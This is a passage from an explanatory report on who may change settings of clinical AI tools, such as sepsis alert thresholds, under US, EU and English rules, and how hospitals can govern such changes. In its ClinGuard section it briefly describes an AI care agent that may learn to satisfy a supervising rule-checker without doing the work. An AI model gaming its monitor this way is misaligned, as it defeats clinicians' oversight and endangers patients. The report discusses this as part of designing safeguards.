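The Act gives high-risk systems already on the market a grace period from the new duties, which generally lasts until somebody significantly changes their design. Separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Omnibus clarified the scope of this grace period. Moving a threshold with an existing control is unlikely to count as a significant change, so a hospital could keep adjusting an old system without bringing it under the Act.

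The relationship between the two laws may change again. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, 2026). Until the AI Act's duties apply, hospitals and suppliers still have to follow existing device law.

### England: the clinical safety officer

The National Health Service in England addresses local changes more directly through two safety standards for health IT, which apply whether or not the software is a medical device. DCB0129 covers manufacturers, and DCB0160 covers the organizations that deploy and use their systems. Each organization must identify how the system could harm patients, judge how likely and serious the harm would be, and decide how to reduce the risk. It records this work in a hazard log and explains in a safety case why the remaining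 risk is acceptable.

The standards also require each organization to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician (such as a doctor, nurse or pharmacist) trained in managing clinical risk. The manufacturer's officer examines the product in general, while the hospital's officer examines how it will work with local staff and patients. Neither officer takes over the bedside clinician's decision about a particular patient.

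DCB0160 requires the hospital to repeat its risk management process when it modifies or updates a system. On an ordinary reading, this includes raising a sepsis threshold from 25 to 35, even though the supplier permits both values. The hospital would have to consider how many more cases the alert would miss and whether staff would misunderstand the absence of an alert. A sensible hazard log would list telling the ward as a condition of the change.

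This is closer to what the invented hospital needed than either the FDA's rules or the EU's. It involves a clinician before the change and applies to changes that may affect patients, even if the product's intended purpose stays the same. But the safety officer can assess only changes she hears about, and an analyst who considers the threshold a technical matter may never tell her. The standards also leave the final decision about acceptable risk to the organization that wants the change, without requiring prior approval from an outside body.

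UK device law still applies to software that counts as a device, and a hospital that substantially modifies such software may legally become its manufacturer. The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has been working on new rules for AI. In 2023 it published joint principles for change control plans with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, planned changes should be limited, based on evidence and transparent to users. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on a new framework for AI in healthcare. In its call for evidence, the commission asked how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organizations and individuals. That question matters for settings because the joint principles, like the FDA's guidance, mainly cover what manufacturers do.

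### Who may change what

The table gives the usual position in each place. The details depend on the product and its instructions, and the EU column includes AI Act duties that do not yet apply.

| Change | United States | European Union | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital moves a threshold within the supplier's range | Hospital decides; supplier remains the manufacturer | Hospital decides, following the instructions; supplier remains the provider | Hospital decides after a safety assessment; supplier remains the manufacturer |
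| Hospital alters the software to go beyond that range | May be altering a device; exemption for local use is uncertain | May take on the duties of manufacturer and provider | Needs a safety assessment; may become the manufacturer |
| Supplier significantly changes the default threshold | Needs FDA authorization or an authorized change plan | May need a notified body's approval | Supplier assesses safety and follows device law |
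| Hospital removes a rule that stops a chatbot giving patients doses | May create a regulated device | May become the provider of a high-risk system | Needs a safety assessment; may create a regulated device |

### The gap inside the permitted range

No hospital in these places needs outside approval to move its threshold from 25 to 35. In the United States, federal device law generally does not require an internal review either. But if the move changed performance as much as going from setting A to setting B in the invented ward, the alert would miss 6 more cases of sepsis for every 1,000 patients, or 120 more a year in a hospital that admits 20,000 such patients annually.

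A regulator's approval of a supplier's range does not show that every setting within it is safe in every hospital, because a range that suits many hospitals has to be wide. A range for Epic's sepsis model that included both Michigan's setting of 14 and Emory's of 37 would allow Michigan to choose 37, where its alert would catch far fewer cases.

Requiring a regulator to approve each change would be the simplest remedy, but it could leave patients worse off. In Aberdeen, Mia's original threshold would have recalled about 35 more women in every 100 than the locally fitted ones. If approval took three months, or about 65 working days, a service that screened 100 women each working day and followed Mia's recommendations would make nearly 2,300 extra recalls while it waited, of which only about 3 would involve a cancer. Hospitals might also stop looking for poor thresholds if correcting them meant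 months of paperwork.

Regulators would struggle with the workload too. If each of the 731 hospitals using Epic's current model changed its threshold once a year, a regulator would receive about 14 applications a week for that product alone. The regulator would also know less than the hospital about local patients and staff, so its review might delay changes without making them much safer.

These are good arguments against requiring approval in advance, but they do not justify letting hospitals make changes in secret. A law could require a hospital to record each change, estimate its effect on missed cases and false alerts, and notify the staff who rely on the alert. In an emergency, the hospital could make the change first and estimate the effect afterwards. The Aberdeen service could have corrected its thresholds quickly under such a rule, because the researchers had already calculated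 the effect on recalls and cancer detection.

A supplier's change control plan could include similar conditions. It could allow a hospital to choose any threshold from 20 to 40 that caught an agreed share of sepsis cases in a local test, instead of authorizing the whole range for every customer. Small hospitals have too few septic patients for a precise test. The supplier could combine data from similar hospitals, but it would have to show that they really were similar. The difference between Michigan and Emory suggests that this is not safe to assume.

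## How a hospital can govern changes to settings

No regulator has to approve raising the sepsis alert's threshold from 25 to 35, so any check on the change has to come from the hospital. *Institutional oversight* is an organisation's continuing duty and power to approve, monitor, change and withdraw a system. It is easy to confuse with approval at purchase, which does not cover later changes to settings. For example, a committee that approved the alert at a threshold of 25 in January did not judge whether to use 35 in June.

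Approval can also go out of date when nobody has changed a setting. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* notes that an unmodified model may behave differently after a change in the patients, the equipment or the way staff code diseases.

Liu and Liu recommend that hospitals approve consequential systems only under written conditions that state the system's purpose, which patients it is for, how much it may do without a human, and who is accountable for it. The approval lasts only while those conditions are met, and the hospital reviews it at fixed intervals and after any material change. The hospital also needs contractual rights to see version histories, pause the system and, where feasible, return to an earlier version. Without these rights, it may be responsible for an alert that it can't inspect or switch off.

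### The unclaimed decision

Suppose the invented ward's setting A is a threshold of 25, setting B is a threshold of 35, and the hospital admits 20,000 such patients a year. When the hospital uses B, a regulator has already cleared the product, a committee has agreed to buy it, and doctors approve each treatment they order. But none of them has explained why, for every 1,000 patients, the hospital should accept 6 more missed cases in return for 96 fewer false alerts.

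This is what Liu and Liu mean by an unclaimed decision. Adding approvals does not solve the problem, because each approver considers a different question. The regulator judges whether the product is acceptable for its stated purpose, the committee decides whether to buy it, and the doctor decides what the individual patient needs.

Regulatory clearance may also be weaker evidence of benefit than a hospital assumes. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registrations and publications for every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by early December 2025. Only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The others may still work, but a hospital can't infer from clearance that patients do better with them.

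Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for a related problem, in which it is unclear who must validate, monitor and correct a system. A hospital could assign each of those tasks to someone and still have a decision that nobody has taken responsibility for. For example, an analyst might be responsible for keeping alerts below 100 a day, although nobody has justified that limit.

Hospitals make many choices without justifying them to the public, including how many nurses work at night, but someone signs the staffing budget and can be asked about it. Liu and Liu don't want a public debate about every algorithm either. They would apply more scrutiny when the consequences are more serious, more people are affected, the decision is harder to reverse, or people have less real choice about it. By most of these standards, a sepsis threshold deserves close scrutiny. The hospital can quickly restore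 the old threshold, but that doesn't help a patient whose infection has already gone unnoticed.

### Voice, contestability and exit

Liu and Liu name three powers a patient might have: *voice* (influence over how the hospital uses a system), *contestability* (a way to have a particular decision reconsidered) and *exit* (a practical way to avoid the AI).

Opting out of scoring is of little use to a patient on the sepsis ward, because nurses would still go first to the patients with alerts and she might wait longer. Contesting the system's output is also difficult, since she can't challenge an alert that never appeared. The hospital can partly make up for this by letting patients and relatives call for a clinical review whenever they are worried, whatever the score. A patient who uses Utah's renewal service is better placed because she can ask for a physician at any point.

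Patients depend mainly on having a say in the sepsis threshold, and they have to give their views as a group before the hospital sets it.

### Changing the sepsis alert step by step

When nurses complain that false alerts are overwhelming them, somebody may propose moving from A to B. A hospital can govern such changes through *change control*, a fixed procedure for proposing, testing, approving, recording and, if necessary, reversing them.

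The hospital names a senior clinician, perhaps the doctor who leads its sepsis work, as responsible for the change, so the analyst who enters the new number doesn't have to make a clinical decision outside her training. Without a named owner, bedside staff have nobody to question about it, and an investigation after a missed case may stop at the doctor on duty.

**Stated reason.** The owner gives a reason for the change that evidence could later disprove. "Too many alerts" is not such a reason. Suppose an audit shows that nurses act promptly on only 60% of true alerts under setting A, or about 17 per 1,000 patients. The owner predicts that they will act promptly on 90% under setting B, or about 20 per 1,000. At 76%, nurses would act promptly on as many true alerts under B as under A. Requiring a prediction protects patients, since the hospital could otherwise call the change a success merely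 because the ward is quieter.

**Local test.** Analysts apply B to past records and then run it in silent mode for three months while A stays live. Both settings use the same score, so the software only has to log the patients who reach 25 but never 35. The hospital should expect about 510 of them, 30 with sepsis (6%, with a margin of error from about 4% to 8%). The test protects the patients who would lose their alerts, because without it the hospital would be trying B out on them. But it can't show whether nurses will respond better under B, because they still receive every alert from A.

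The doctors and nurses who receive the alerts review the charts of the 30 septic patients. They may find that most were already on antibiotics, so the alert would have added little, or that many were recovering from bowel surgery, in which case the surgical ward could keep the old threshold. This step protects the authority of the staff who have to work with the alert. Without their review, the hospital might reduce one department's workload by making another department less safe.

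**Patient representation.** Patients' representatives need a question they can answer without statistical training, such as whether 16 unnecessary checks are worth it to find one more person with sepsis. Liu and Liu would let representatives help set the conditions for consequential systems. If a high-impact system is one that patients can't avoid, representatives could also require a reconsideration or pause it. Liu and Liu cite two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members and lasting five days. A hospital couldn't hold a jury for every change, but it could ask a panel once how to weigh missed cases against false alarms and use the answer for several years. If patients have no say, staff make that judgment, and they experience every false alert but may never hear about a missed case.

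The medical director signs a statement that the hospital expects the change to result in 120 more septic patients without an alert and 1,920 fewer false alerts each year. This makes the hospital responsible for the tradeoff, rather than the owner alone. Without the statement, managers could later describe the change as a technical adjustment. A director who is unwilling to sign should not approve the change.

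**Notice to users.** Before the change, the hospital tells everyone who uses the alert what the new threshold is, when it takes effect, and that a patient who stays at 30 will no longer trigger an alert. Some staff won't read an email, so the threshold should also appear on the screen and be mentioned at shift handovers. Notice protects the bedside clinician's judgment, and without it another doctor can repeat Thursday night's mistake.

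For each change to a setting, the hospital records the old and new values, the reason, the approvals and the exact time. The imaging platform in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) logs the model version, the time and the clinician's interaction for every output. A log for a sepsis tool should also include the threshold in force. The record protects both the patient and the doctor, because without it neither can show which threshold applied at the time of care.

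**Monitoring.** The owner checks the prediction against what happens on the ward. This protects patients and the nurses whose complaints prompted the change, because it shows whether B has helped them. Without monitoring, a threshold may stay in place long after the reason for it has gone.

The hospital decides in advance what would trigger a **rollback**, such as staff still responding to fewer than 76% of true alerts after three months. Without this plan, people may argue for weeks about whether to act. Liu and Liu would also let a named person outside the team that runs the system call for a review, which protects staff and patients from an owner who is reluctant to admit a mistake. Staff also need notice if the setting returns to 25, because the meaning of the alert changes again.

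### Signals that can mislead

After the change, the hospital has several signals to monitor, but each has more than one explanation.

| Signal | Good explanation | Bad explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few overrides | The advice is good | Staff accept it without thinking | Compare what staff do after true and false alerts |
| Fewer alerts | There are fewer false alarms | The software has stopped receiving some patients' data | Count the patients scored as well as the alerts |
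| Fewer recorded missed cases | The alert finds more sepsis | Staff are diagnosing less of it | Review a random sample of patients who had no alert |
| Similar results across groups | The alert works for everyone | Small groups have too few cases to reveal a gap | Combine several months and read individual charts |

Whether a low override rate is a good sign depends on what staff do when they accept an alert. Under B, about 19% of patients with an alert have sepsis. If nurses assess 90% of these patients, they are using the alert as intended, but if doctors give 90% of them antibiotics for sepsis, most of the patients treated do not have it. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* counts later actions as evidence, along with overrides and acceptances.

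Missed cases matter more, but they are harder to count because staff have to search for sepsis among patients who had no alert. The numbers also vary by chance. Under B, the hospital should expect to miss about 30 cases a month. If sensitivity fell from 55% to 45%, it would miss about 37, but a one-month rise of that size could easily be chance. Over three months, it would miss about 110 cases instead of 90, which would be stronger evidence that sensitivity had fallen.

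*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* warns that a system may stay accurate overall while getting worse for particular patients or devices. Suppose young adults account for 5% of sepsis cases and the alert's sensitivity for them drops from 55% to 25%. Overall sensitivity would fall by only 1.5 percentage points. In three months the hospital would see about 10 young adults with sepsis, so reading all their charts would be more useful than waiting for a statistically clear result.

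Reviewers also need a plan for choosing charts. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026), which draws on 350,000 AI coaching conversations, argues that occasional, unplanned review is likely to miss important failures, while reading every message would exhaust clinicians. It treats changes to decision thresholds after a review as one sign that oversight is working. A hospital that has reviewed an alert for years without changing anything should ask whether anyone acts on the findings.

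### ClinGuard's thresholds

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that would automate parts of change control. The software supervises AI agents that coordinate care, for example by arranging a nursing home place for a patient who is leaving hospital. When an agent proposes an action, a separate program with fixed rules approves it, returns it for revision, blocks it or escalates it to a person.

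The program's confidence cut-off might start at 0.9, and the hospital then adjusts it to the risk of the task. Changing a medication needs a higher cut-off than drafting an administrative letter. Every cut-off has a version number, and local staff can move it only within a declared range. Before a change, the hospital tests the new version on stored cases to see which actions it would newly allow or block. For the sepsis alert, the equivalent is the list of 510 patients.

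If staff override the program more often than a set limit, the hospital adjusts the threshold in silent mode and restores it to live use only after clinicians review it. ClinGuard also raises an alarm if the program starts approving every proposal when its rules haven't changed recently, because the agent may have learned to satisfy the rules without doing the work. It is sensible to treat a very low rejection rate as a warning, but this alarm measures only agreement between two pieces of software, so it would not detect a doctor who signs everything.

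Nobody has used ClinGuard in live care. In bench tests, Wu and colleagues planted faults in 1,500 proposals, and the program caught 91% of them in synthetic patient records and 87% in past hospital records. They derived the faults from the program's own rules, so it may catch a smaller share of naturally occurring errors. No proposal in the tests was approved, partly because the records lacked required forms. The tests show that ClinGuard can stop bad actions, but not that it will approve good ones. A trial planned at Duke would introduce it to hospital units in random order, first in silent mode and then with human approval of every action that reaches people outside the unit's own systems.

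Even after a successful trial, a hospital would still have to justify its thresholds. ClinGuard could show who approved a range of 20 to 40 for a sepsis alert, but not whether a threshold of 35 is worth the extra missed cases.

### Staged autonomy

ClinGuard also limits what an agent may do. At level 0, the agent drafts actions but does not carry them out. At level 1, a human must approve each action, and at level 2, the agent may carry out certain low-risk administrative tasks alone. Poor results, such as a run of near misses, automatically move the agent down a level.

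*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a similar progression from monitoring, to recommendations that people review, to limited direct action. Its central principle is that a system may gain autonomy only when evidence justifies it. Utah's renewal pilot does not follow this principle closely, because its agreement reduces physician review after a fixed number of patients without requiring a particular score.

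The framework is a conceptual proposal, and a hospital would have to decide what counts as "convincing" evidence for the highest level. Even 250 consecutive renewals without an error would still be consistent with a true error rate of just over 1%. A hospital that wanted to rule out a rate above 0.5% would need about 600 error-free renewals.

Evidence gathered at one setting also may not apply to another. If an agent has a good record with a confidence cut-off of 0.95, lowering the cut-off to 0.90 gives it harder cases it has never handled alone. The hospital should review those cases in full before it lets the agent keep its level.

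### The AMA toolkit

The American Medical Association's toolkit is more conventional. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* describes its eight steps, which include making an executive accountable, writing a policy, evaluating vendors and overseeing the tools in use. The AMA developed the toolkit with the consultancy Manatt Health and supplies worksheets, sample forms and example policies, which could save a hospital without an AI committee a lot of work.

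At minimum, a hospital's AI policy should cover permitted and prohibited uses (such as entering patients' health information into a public chatbot, which is prohibited), transparency, retention of information, and training for everyone who uses AI, according to a Fierce Healthcare article about a policy toolkit. This list does not include who may change a clinical threshold, so a hospital that starts from the toolkit should add that rule itself. The article reports no test of whether the toolkit makes care safer.

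*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a deployed agent that works inside patients' electronic records. The agent's overseers combined controlled experiments, clinician feedback and technical monitoring in one system. The paper presents this as evidence that continuous oversight is feasible and notes that such reports remain rare. This evidence does not show that patients benefit.

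### What hospitals do now

Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* that none of the 12 studies in a review described a formal way for clinicians to oversee an AI system after its launch, though nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing. Yesil doesn't name the review, so readers can't check how its researchers chose the studies. A study may also leave out an arrangement that existed, especially if it is about how a team built a model. The finding is plausible, but it doesn't show what share of hospitals lack oversight.

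Published guidance may contribute to the gap. Evans's (2026) review of guidance frameworks cites earlier work that found very little coverage of stakeholder engagement. If guidance doesn't include a step for involving staff, a hospital could follow it carefully and still leave out its nurses.

The figures for hospitals are somewhat better. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national US sample in which 58.1% of hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024, although most of those did not check continuously for changes in performance. This is consistent with Yesil's report, because a data team can monitor a model without asking clinicians anything. *From Algorithm to Bedside* states that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated. Both could be true, since a hospital that monitors one tool out of twenty may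 count itself among the 58.1%.

*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist to two AI deployments in the NHS after the fact. When the systems went live or began their pilots, data governance and procurement were relatively complete, but local testing, staff readiness and rules for monitoring or stopping the systems were less complete. The study covered only two deployments and did not check whether different assessors would score them alike, so it is weak evidence about the NHS as a whole. It does suggest that completed procurement is a poor indicator of whether a ward is ready to use a system.

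### Are committees too slow?

Suppose change control delays the move from A to B by three months. In that time, nurses receive 480 false alerts that B would have prevented, and handling them takes 80 hours at 10 minutes each. If the hospital had switched at once, 30 septic patients would have lost their alerts over the same period, so the delay seems worthwhile for this change.

Delay is much harder to defend when a setting has plainly failed, as when the equipment upgrade in Aberdeen sharply raised Mia's recall rate. A hospital could let one senior clinician change a threshold immediately if she records the change and tells the ward before it takes effect. Because temporary fixes tend to become permanent, the old value would return automatically after 14 days unless the usual reviewers had approved the new one.

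Hospitals can also match the level of review to the stakes. Liu and Liu would allow an abbreviated review for uses that are low-impact, easy to reverse and genuinely optional. They acknowledge that governance can delay useful systems, tire the people who take part and favour large organisations, but they have not tested whether their proposals avoid these problems. Automated governance checks need not be slow. In the ClinGuard bench tests, they took less than 1% of the time for each transaction.

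### Hospitals without the staff

Hussein, Zink and colleagues reviewed 22 governance frameworks from 2019 to 2024 and found that the frameworks often assumed extensive resources. A small hospital may have no data scientist and too few cases for a useful statistical test. In three months of silent mode, a hospital with 2,000 such patients a year would identify about 51 who would lose their alerts, 3 of them with sepsis. The true rate of sepsis among patients who would lose their alerts could be anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

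But a small hospital can read every chart, which would be laborious for a large one. At 10 minutes each, 51 charts would take a clinician about a day. Liu and Liu suggest that small organisations also use an existing safety lead and patient advisory body, standard forms, and experts shared across a region. These experts can test the model, but the hospital remains responsible for deciding whether the threshold suits its wards.

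If a hospital can't secure the essential conditions for review, Liu and Liu recommend that it restrict the system or decline to use it. That is reasonable for a tool with unproven benefits. But if an alert has been shown to save lives elsewhere, going without it could cause more deaths than a modestly wrong threshold would. The hospital would then do better to borrow reviewers from a larger neighbour than to switch the alert off.
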